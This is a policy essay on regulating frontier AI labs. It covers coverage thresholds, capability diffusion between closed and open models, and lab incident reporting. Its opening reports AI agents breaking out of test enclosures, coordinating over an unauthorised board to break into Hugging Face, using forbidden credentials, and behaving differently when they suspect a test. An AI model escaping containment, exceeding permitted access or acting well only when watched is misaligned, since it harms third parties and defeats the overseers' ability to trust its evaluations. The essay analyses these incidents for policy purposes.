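In July 2026, the labs' own experiments did damage. About 700 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to better isolate and monitor its systems, and delayed some larger training runs until late August.

Anthropic had similar trouble, and by September it had disclosed four hacking incidents involving its own models, CBS News reported. It first told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests and did not show that the models had bad aims. It later withdrew part of that explanation, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Bad configuration and bad behavior can both be present, because misconfiguration explains how a model could get out of a test but not why it then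 broke into other systems.

The labs say their newer models behave better. OpenAI built traps that resembled the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, and its older model went after the forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests without the usual safeguards, while the newer model, Astra, never did. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened enclosure. Most could be solved only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the enclosure in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Even 3.1 percent means more than 50 escapes. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (the same model with stricter safeguards) also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic admits that this makes their behavior outside a test harder to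 predict. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same figures.

These incidents bear on whether to regulate developers or users. A rule about uses could not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, as the previous section explained. A government review before release would also have come too late, because the harm happened during the testing that such a review relies on. Here, the number of attempts is how often a lab runs its agents, and the chance of an accident depends on how well the lab isolates and watches them. Only the lab controls these two factors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that building and testing models internally carries growing risks.

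Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that a catastrophe caused by certain kinds of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) is more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use. If Anthropic is right, a law that applies only once a model is sold would miss most of this danger.

A real catastrophe may still be unlikely. In July Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its Opus 5 model as "very low", and in November it rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low". METR, the evaluator that Sacks considers too close to Anthropic, questioned the methods behind the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. The UK institute and METR both tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but outsiders still depend on a lab for most of what they know about its internal work.

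Small losses of control have already happened at two leading labs. The case for requiring isolation, monitoring and incident reports is therefore easier to establish than any claim about biology, because it doesn't depend on a forecast. The evidence that a loss of control could kill many people consists of arguments about future models. A legislature could reasonably ask for more information based on those arguments, but it would need better evidence before permanently halting a lab's research.

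### The case that labs exaggerate

A lab that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how powerful the model is. When Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying its next training run, its shares were up by 8 percent, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*. Shares move for many reasons, but investors were not alarmed. Sceptics add that the labs choose the tests, set the pass marks and decide what to publish.

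They can also point to impressive test scores that meant less in practice. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties (METR 2026). That summer, novices with o3 and several other leading models produced a virus no more often than those with search engines. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that creating a dangerous virus is not as simple as putting its genetic material into cells. The network tests without defenders may be misleading in the same way.

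The objection is strongest against the biology evidence, which rests mostly on the labs' ratings. It is weaker against the British cyber tests, which a government body designed and ran, and it hardly applies to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had a real victim.

Labs also have reasons to understate danger. Anthropic, for example, has to add costly safeguards once a model crosses one of its thresholds. One threshold is met if AI doubles the speed of the company's own research. The system card for Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model fell short of this, although METR estimated that a newer internal model sped up research about 1.9 times, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 2.3. A day after the release, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. thezvi calls the company's reasoning in the system card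 "motivated grasping at straws".

So a lab gains from seeming to have a powerful model but loses if that power triggers an expensive rule. This suggests being somewhat suspicious when a lab makes dramatic announcements, and rather more suspicious when it finds that its model falls just below a threshold.

### Evidence that would settle it

For biology, someone should repeat the trial with current models and many more people. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a doubling from a 6.6 percent success rate takes roughly 300 participants per group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. One group should be trained biologists, and another should use only an open-weight model, so that the trial also measures how much the leading labs add beyond what anyone can download. If the best models raised success by no more than a fifth, the biological case for special rules would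 be much weaker. If they tripled it, a power to delay releases would be much harder to oppose.

Britain may be able to run such trials. It has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The companies could therefore pay up to two-thirds of the cost of checking their own products. As with the factory auditors in Gujarat, it would help if the companies had no say in who does the checking.

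The UK institute plans to test models' cyberattacks against networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond. A simulation can't show how many real attacks succeed, but insurers and police forces could count successful attacks before and after each new generation of models, separating well-defended victims from the rest. If successful attacks stayed level while the models improved, defenders would probably be keeping up.

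For their own work, labs have published incidents and test results but not the number of comparable agent runs, which the state laws don't require. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate the incident rate. Four incidents in ten thousand runs would be alarming, and four in ten billion much less so. A regulator could ask each lab for the number of runs, along with every case in which an agent got out of its enclosure and did no harm. Airlines have reported near misses for decades, partly because near misses are much more common than crashes and so give them more to learn from.

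## Whether capability is concentrating or spreading

Rules for a handful of labs can contain the danger of a frontier model only while nobody else has an equally capable one. People disagree about how long that lasts. Sacks calls OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, yet anyone can download Chinese models that are not far behind theirs. Both sides can find supporting figures, partly because the figures measure different things. A company may have the best model but lose its lead within weeks, rent its computers from a competitor, and have fewer users than a cheaper rival.

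### Who has the best model

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times and concludes that competition has become much fiercer.

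In many of these changes, however, the new leading model came from the same company as the old one. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro replaced GPT-5.3 Codex and then lost the lead to GPT-5.5 Pro, and all three are OpenAI models. The table groups the leading models by company, using Epoch AI's slightly different list from September. Its day counts run from February 29, 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 9, 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead.

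| Company | Models that took the lead | Days in the lead | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 124 | 15% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 5% |

By this count, the lead changed companies nine times. From September 2024 to June 2026, only Google interrupted OpenAI's lead, once for 16 days and once for 23 days.

OpenAI was usually in front, but the margins were often so small that customers would hardly have noticed. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, although each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead, so some changes in the lead may be noise.

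The top AI model's lead is better measured by how many months its followers need to catch up than by percentage differences on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong considers a claim that the top model's advantage over the rest has shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent, and writes that if so, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. But percentages on this index mean little, because its zero point is arbitrary. Claude Fable 5 scores about 3 percent more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the difference would be 9 percent, even though neither model had changed.

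### How far behind the followers are

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the recalculations Epoch ran to allow for uncertainty. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

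An earlier Epoch study found that open models lagged by three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the lag seems to have grown slightly. The six-month figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and Epoch can't score models that labs haven't released.

Open models have gained ground in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts their lag behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated company network described in the previous section, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven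 months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

The narrower gap may not last. In April 2026, AISI measured one of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 only matched models from before that jump. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, released in July, better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind. If he was right, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between September and November. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November, on the same tasks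 would be a good check of his estimate.

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. These lags are for the best models, which are usually too big for a home computer. Models that run on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match frontier performance, Epoch AI found. A criminal group that can rent a server can therefore get that performance sooner than a teenager with a gaming computer.

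### Who owns the computers and who has the customers

According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the companies that run the largest data centers will spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and their capital spending may exceed $1 trillion in 2027. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record, Freedom Bunker (2026) reports. That would pay for about six weeks of the data-center companies' spending this year. Control of computing is thus much more concentrated than the ability to train a good model, and the biggest owners are mostly cloud companies rather than AI labs, though Google is both.

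Revenue from selling models is concentrated too. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Both figures extrapolate revenue from a short period to a full year, and the two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently. Google earns much of its return on AI through search and office software, so no comparable figure exists for its models.

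OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's users are shopping around, so they are more likely than most customers to choose a cheap model. American companies pay up to 30 times less for Chinese open models, according to Freedom Bunker. If that price difference applied to all of OpenRouter's traffic, a 61 percent share of usage would bring in only about 5 percent of the revenue.

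### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are a duopoly

In September Sacks based his claim on market share, revenue growth and model capability, according to Townhall. He had a good case on capability, since the eight highest-scoring models on Epoch's index at the start of that month all came from those two companies. Kimi K3 was ninth, about five points behind the leader, and Google's best model was just below it. The revenue figures, though limited, also support him.

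By late November the claim was weaker. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and it says the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on one index of coding agents. On another index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both rankings come from Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, and one strong result doesn't show that two models are equal overall. But Google has at least become a serious third competitor again, and it has far more computing power of its own than Anthropic.

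Prices don't fit a duopoly either, if the word means two sellers who face little competition. The price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. Two sellers who compete hard can also cut prices, and those figures end well before Sacks made his claim. Still, a buyer content with last year's performance has many suppliers.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic were a duopoly, that wouldn't support Sacks's conclusion that they could slow the frontier by themselves. Amodei estimates that American frontier labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the two companies stopped work for a year, another lab would probably be leading by the end of it. For the same reason, a safety law that covered only those two companies would soon fail to cover the kind of model it was written for.

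### What a four-month lag amounts to

Multiplying a lag in months by the monthly pace of progress converts it into points. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a follower four months behind trails by 4 × 14 ÷ 12, or 4.7 points. That is less than the 8-point gap Epoch measured, mainly because the four-month lag is based on Epoch's lenient test for catching up. The stricter test's six-month lag converts to 7 points.

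METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that, by this measure, Claude went from 4-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks in April 2026. The length has doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, a follower's task length is half the leader's if it lags by four months, and halves again with each further four months of lag. When the leader can complete 12-hour tasks, a follower four months behind can complete 6-hour tasks.

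The next table shows what happens if everyone progresses twice as fast, so that the index rises 28 points a year and task length doubles every two months.

| Lag | Pace of progress | Points behind | Follower's longest task when the leader's is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Present pace | 4.7 | 6 hours |
| 4 months | Twice as fast | 9.3 | 3 hours |
| 7 months | Present pace | 8.2 | About 3.5 hours |
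| 7 months | Twice as fast | 16.3 | About 1 hour |

A lag of constant length therefore means a bigger difference in ability when progress speeds up. According to Epoch AI, the index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, so a four-month lag now means a gap of nearly twice as many points as it did before.

The two arguments for special rules depend on different columns of this table. A hospital that must fix its software before criminals get a new hacking model needs time, and it has four months at either pace. Someone who wants to use a lab's best model to overpower everyone else needs an advantage in ability, and that advantage is larger at the faster pace.

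### Why leads could become longer

The lag would grow if the leader sped up and the others didn't. Suppose a follower starts four months, or 4.7 points, behind the leading lab and keeps gaining 14 points a year, while the leader speeds up from 14 to 28. After a year the gap is 18.7 points, which the leader covers in eight months at its new pace, so the lag has doubled.

A lab might pull ahead by using AI for its own research. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on November 5. The test scores of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Most of the help came from models assisting human researchers,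 and METR did not think AI could yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

The estimate is rough, and METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful.

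Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right that rivals don't know how Anthropic did it, this is some evidence that its lead could grow, though it is also convenient for a company to keep such evidence secret.

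A lab's lead could also grow without outsiders seeing it, because labs keep some models for internal use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased and finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of November. The company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, so it was not fully using everything it withheld. But public scores become a poorer measure of the real lead the longer such a pause lasts.

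Withholding a model may also slow the labs that are behind. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, but only if they have access to the better model. But Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos models.

None of this establishes that leads are getting longer. METR studied one company, and that company's rivals also use AI for research. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was seeing early signs of the same process. If every lab speeds up equally, the lags stay the same in months, as in the table. The public record is mixed, since open models are slightly further behind on Epoch's general index but closer in hacking. A government could learn more by requiring each large lab to report, in confidence, when a model finished training, when staff began to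 use it, and how it scored. Officials could then compare the best model inside each lab with the best one available to the public.

### When the two arguments conflict

A legislator seems to contradict herself if she warns both that dangerous AI will soon be in everyone's hands and that two companies will control it. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January that can break into well-defended networks. If an equally capable open-weight model appears in May, a law that keeps the lab's model off the market prevents misuse for four months. If nobody else can build such a model for four years, the law protects the public for much longer, but only the lab's executives can use the model during that time.

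Graylin and Rosenwasser think the first case is the realistic one. GLM-5.2 came out within days of the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, and Z.ai advertised it as a model anyone could download and run on their own hardware. They describe the release as a response to the order, but Z.ai can't have trained the model in a few days, so at most it adjusted the date and the advertising. Still, foreign customers did have an alternative, even if it was several months behind. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that three years of American limits on chip exports failed to hold China back, and may have pushed its companies to build cheaper models and give them away.

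Both arguments can still be right if a model several months behind the frontier is already dangerous and the leader's advantage is also large. The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, so one that can guide someone through making a virus remains dangerous even after a lab builds a better one. Power over others depends on how capable a model is compared with its rivals, and when progress is fast, even a short lag leaves a large gap in ability. In the last row of the table, a follower seven months behind can do one-hour tasks, which may be enough to run a fraud but is little use against an opponent whose models work unaided for 12 hours.

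The fear of concentrated power and the fear of misuse can also both be justified, because some kinds of harm need more computing power than others. A criminal may need only one copy of a model. A government that wants to replace thousands of officials, or a lab that wants to automate its research, has to run huge numbers of copies at once. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone run a single copy, but only the few companies that can afford the data centers can run it on that scale. If computing power also became cheap and widely available, there would be much less reason to fear concentrated power and more reason to fear misuse.

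Both arguments fail if progress slows before models become very dangerous. Trailing labs would then catch up with a leader whose best model adds little risk, and general law could deal with most of the harm. Disclosure rules would have placed little burden on the labs in the meantime, which is one reason to prefer them while the pace of progress is uncertain.

### Which rules still work when open models follow

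AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, much like the adaptation buffers that Toner wants to use. The open models that AISI tested had weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but it usually complied when the testers asked again. As explained in the section on dual-use, a duty to test and warn remains useful even when rivals are close behind. A duty to protect weights also remains useful, since a thief who copies an unreleased model eliminates the lag.

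Once an equally capable open model is available, blocking a closed one protects few people and may push customers towards a model that nobody monitors.

Amodei's proposal that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one is harder to judge. The wait is half to three-quarters of a four-month lead. A lab could still train and sell models during that time, so it would lose less of its lead than that, but Chinese labs would not have to wait at all. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills meant to slow China, including one on chip security. His case therefore depends partly on chip controls working, and Graylin and Rosenwasser deny that they do.

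A legislature doesn't have to predict how fast capability will spread. It could make a restriction on releasing a model end when independent testers find that an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability. Duties about a lab's internal use of its models should continue after that, because outsiders can't learn what the lab is doing with its unreleased models by examining an open-weight one.

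## Where to draw the line between covered and uncovered firms

A legislature can be right that some AI models are dangerous and still write a law that covers the wrong firms. If it imposed duties on "developers of dangerous models", firms would disagree about which of them that meant, so it has to define the covered firms by something officials can measure. Driving laws face the same problem and use age. A minimum age of 17 is hard to defend against 16 or 18, but an age limit makes sense because the youngest drivers crash more often. A minimum height would be just as easy to enforce but arbitrary, because tall people don't drive better than short ones.

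A firm that barely crosses a threshold has little ground to complain that the exact number is arbitrary, but it has a strong complaint if the law measures the wrong thing. The main candidate measures for AI labs are training compute, revenue, research spending, number of users, and results on tests of what a model can do.

### The thresholds in law and in Anthropic's proposal

| Instrument | Training compute | Financial test | Who can change the thresholds |
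|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as enacted | More than 10^25 operations | None | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | For the heavier duties, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, including affiliates | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department by January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |
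| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2029 |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Not settled, but an agency would review the criteria at least yearly |

Anthropic's compute figure is 10^25, and not the 10^26 given in the section on the case against special rules.

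In the EU, the compute figure is only a starting point. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". A provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) counts seven criteria for that decision, including the model's size, test results and number of users. In the three states the figure is final, so a model just below 10^26 is not a frontier model however capable it is.

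### Training compute

Engineers often estimate the compute for a training run with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states'.

Training compute appeals to legislators because models that use more of it are usually more capable. Developers also know early how much a model will use. They have to reserve computers well before training starts, so the EU can ask them to notify its AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* sets out.

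But Bullock and colleagues point out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can drift from its purpose at either step. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no research identifies 10^26 operations as the point where models become especially dangerous. Most supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, treated the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

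In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. OpenAI had trained both to reason through a question before answering, and such models do better when they have longer to reason. The extra reasoning uses computing power after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. They cite an estimate of about 100 billion weights from a Microsoft paper, but warn that it could be wrong. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly 11 times what Meta reported using for Llama 3. This is only a rough check, since reinforcement learning doesn't follow the same formula.

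A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many firms, and increasingly will, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies will eventually train models above it. If Sacks is right that leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, the EU's threshold of 10^25 already covers models trained with a hundredth of that compute.

SB 1047 tried to correct the two errors in separate drafts. The May 2024 draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which could have included an efficient small model. The final version dropped this rule and covered a model only if training it cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded large models once they became cheap to train.

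A developer can stay under a compute threshold by stopping a training run early and using more compute when the model answers, or by distilling a small model from a large one. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, New York's law originally covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, and it counted a developer as large once it had spent $100 million on compute for frontier models. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither rule.

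The amended text seems to avoid the problem Sacks raised about start-ups that adapt someone else's open-weight model, because it counts a firm as a frontier developer only if the firm itself has used, or intends to use, the full amount of compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the law does not cover companies that only host other firms' models or build applications on them.

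### Which operations count

Suppose a lab's final training run takes 8 × 10^25 operations. Before that, the lab used 1.5 × 10^25 to have another model write practice problems, and 2 × 10^25 on a training run that failed halfway. The total is 8 × 10^25 if only the final run counts, 9.5 × 10^25 if the practice problems are included, and 11.5 × 10^25 if the failed run is included too. Only the last total crosses the states' threshold.

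The state laws count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that such work once took about 1 percent of a model's compute and that by 2025 observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. But the definitions don't mention failed runs or practice problems written by other models, so regulators in three states could interpret the same wording differently.

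Other cases are harder. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computing power that serves its customers might count as training. A lab might also use a covered model to discover a better design, and then train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer these questions, but they expect the answers to be intricate and expect labs near the line to arrange their work around them. Regulators would then have to audit training records to find out which labs the law covers, and the audits would not in themselves improve safety.

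### Revenue, research spending and users

Revenue shows whether a firm can afford to comply. The California legislature said in its findings on SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (reprinted in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab funded by investors may have a very capable model before it has anything to sell, while a supermarket chain may have billions in revenue and a harmless model.

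The states' test also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A lab whose revenue passes $500 million in February 2027 doesn't count as large until January 2028. A firm can't avoid the test by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, since the laws add up the revenue of affiliates. Anthropic's version counts only revenue from AI, which spares the supermarket but creates a new way to cheat. A company that puts AI answers into its search engine could attribute most of the advertising income to ordinary search.

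Regulators could draw the line by research spending, which shows whether a firm is seriously trying to build frontier models. A spending threshold would cover a rich lab that has no product, and each firm could tell from its own budget whether it was covered. But the threshold would miss a firm that found a cheap way to build frontier models, and DeepSeek's low-cost training run suggests this can happen. A firm near the threshold could also avoid coverage by relabeling some of its research as product engineering.

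A threshold based on the number of users suits duties about appeals and backup plans, because it reflects how many people a failure would affect. It is a poor measure of the danger from misuse, since a single user could start an epidemic. Users are also hard to count. If a bank with ten million customers builds a model into its app, the lab could report one user or ten million.

### Tests of capability

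A test for dangerous abilities comes closest to measuring what the law is meant to address. However, nobody can fully test a model until it exists, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that dangerous properties are hardest to measure during training. Experts also disagree about which results should cause alarm.

A capability trigger also gives developers a reason to avoid finding out what their models can do. If a bad test result brings a firm under regulation, its managers may skip the test or run it with the model on its weakest settings.

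A legislature can reduce the problem by using two triggers. Every developer above some level of compute or spending would have to test its models, and a dangerous result would trigger further duties. Developers could not avoid these duties by refusing to test, but they would still benefit from testing carelessly, so someone outside the firm would have to check the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a capability trigger may be reasonable for models that clearly show a highly dangerous ability, although they want legislators to draft it cautiously.

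### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the firm the main target of regulation. Their sample clause covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It defines this research as work on broadly trained models that aims at abilities comparable to or beyond typical human cognition. They offer the dollar figure only as an illustration. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold because companies change more slowly than models.

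Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI labs with drug companies and banks. American law mostly regulates drugs product by product. A pill that leaves the factory in good condition usually stays safe whatever the manufacturer does next. Much of bank regulation applies to the firm, because a failure in a bank's internal controls can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier lab is more like a bank, because a new way around its safeguards, or a lapse in its internal controls, can make a safe model dangerous.

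The comparison fits models that run on the lab's own servers but fits open-weight models badly, since the lab can't recall them. A lab that publishes weights is more like a drug company, so a rule about the individual model makes more sense for it.

Regulating the firm also addresses dangers that arise from combining models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a lab has both a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. Neither may be alarming alone, but the agent could get that knowledge from the weaker model. Dozens of small models working together could also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took little compute to train.

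A rule that covers firms rather than models doesn't have to define when a model is new. Labs adjust their models constantly, and SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" one. It leaves each large lab to explain in its framework when a change is big enough to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that labs instead report at regular intervals on new abilities in anything they are training, storing or running. They would add an extra report whenever a decision is likely to bring a substantial gain in capability.

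Firms might try to evade the spending threshold by dividing their research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already handle such splitting in banking and labor law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. Their sample clause doesn't combine the spending of related companies, but a legislature could borrow SB 53's definition of an affiliate.

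The objection that a small firm may build a dangerous model is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for large firms would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They think such rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced labs would go on producing new risks, but they write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate everyone else. The California legislature similarly acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

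A large firm may spend billions on models that turn out to be harmless. Reporting on them would cost it a tiny part of its budget, so a spending threshold can justify requiring firms to disclose information about their models. But to block a release, regulators need evidence about the particular model.

### Five invented developers

Suppose there are five firms. Alder is a leading lab. Birch has wealthy investors and uses its model only internally. Cedar is a lab of 40 people with an unusually efficient training method. Dogwood is a supermarket chain that trained its own shopping assistant, and Elm makes companion chatbots. All except Birch offer their models in Europe. A perfect test would find a dangerous ability in the models of Alder, Birch and Cedar.

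| Developer | Training compute | Gross revenue | AI revenue | AI research spending | Monthly users | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10^27 | $30 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | 500 million | Yes |
| Birch | 4 × 10^26 | $0 | $0 | $2 billion | 0 | Yes |
| Cedar | 4 × 10^25 | $60 million | $60 million | $90 million | 1 million | Yes |
| Dogwood | 2 × 10^26 | $80 billion | $10 million | $400 million | 30 million | No |
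| Elm | 3 × 10^25 | $700 million | $700 million | $200 million | 120 million | No |

The next table applies each trigger alone, then in the combinations used in laws and proposals. The user threshold is 45 million, as in the Digital Services Act.

| Trigger | Covers | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 | All five | None | Dogwood, Elm |
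| Compute above 10^26 | Alder, Birch, Dogwood | Cedar | Dogwood |
| Gross revenue above $500 million | Alder, Dogwood, Elm | Birch, Cedar | Dogwood, Elm |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Alder, Birch | Cedar | None |
| At least 45 million users | Alder, Elm | Birch, Cedar | Elm |
| Perfect capability test | Alder, Birch, Cedar | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Alder, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm | Birch | Dogwood, Elm, unless they rebut the presumption |
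| State laws, heavier duties | Alder, Dogwood | Birch, Cedar | Dogwood |
| Anthropic's proposal | Alder, Birch, Elm | Cedar | Elm |

These results depend on the invented firms. Research spending works well as a test partly because neither of the harmless firms spends $1 billion, and it would also cover Dogwood if Dogwood tripled its research budget. The perfect test doesn't exist, and even if it did, someone would have to run it on Birch and Cedar before the law could apply to them.

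The state laws draw this line worst. They place the same duties on a supermarket as on Alder, and they leave out two developers with dangerous models. But a supermarket has little reason to train a model large enough to be covered when it can rent one. Leaving out Cedar is the more realistic problem, because Cedar needed only a twenty-fifth of Alder's compute and trailing labs tend to match the leaders within months.

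Regulators could require every developer above 10^25 operations to run a short screening test, like the one suggested for the invented virus law. This would catch Cedar without burdening the harmless firms much. Dogwood and Elm would pass and have no further duties, while Cedar would fail and have to secure the model that failed and limit access to it. Alder and Birch would also have firm-wide duties, such as reporting on internal use, because they spend more than $1 billion a year. This is more complicated than a single threshold, but each firm could see which fact about it or its model led to each duty.

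### Keeping the definitions up to date

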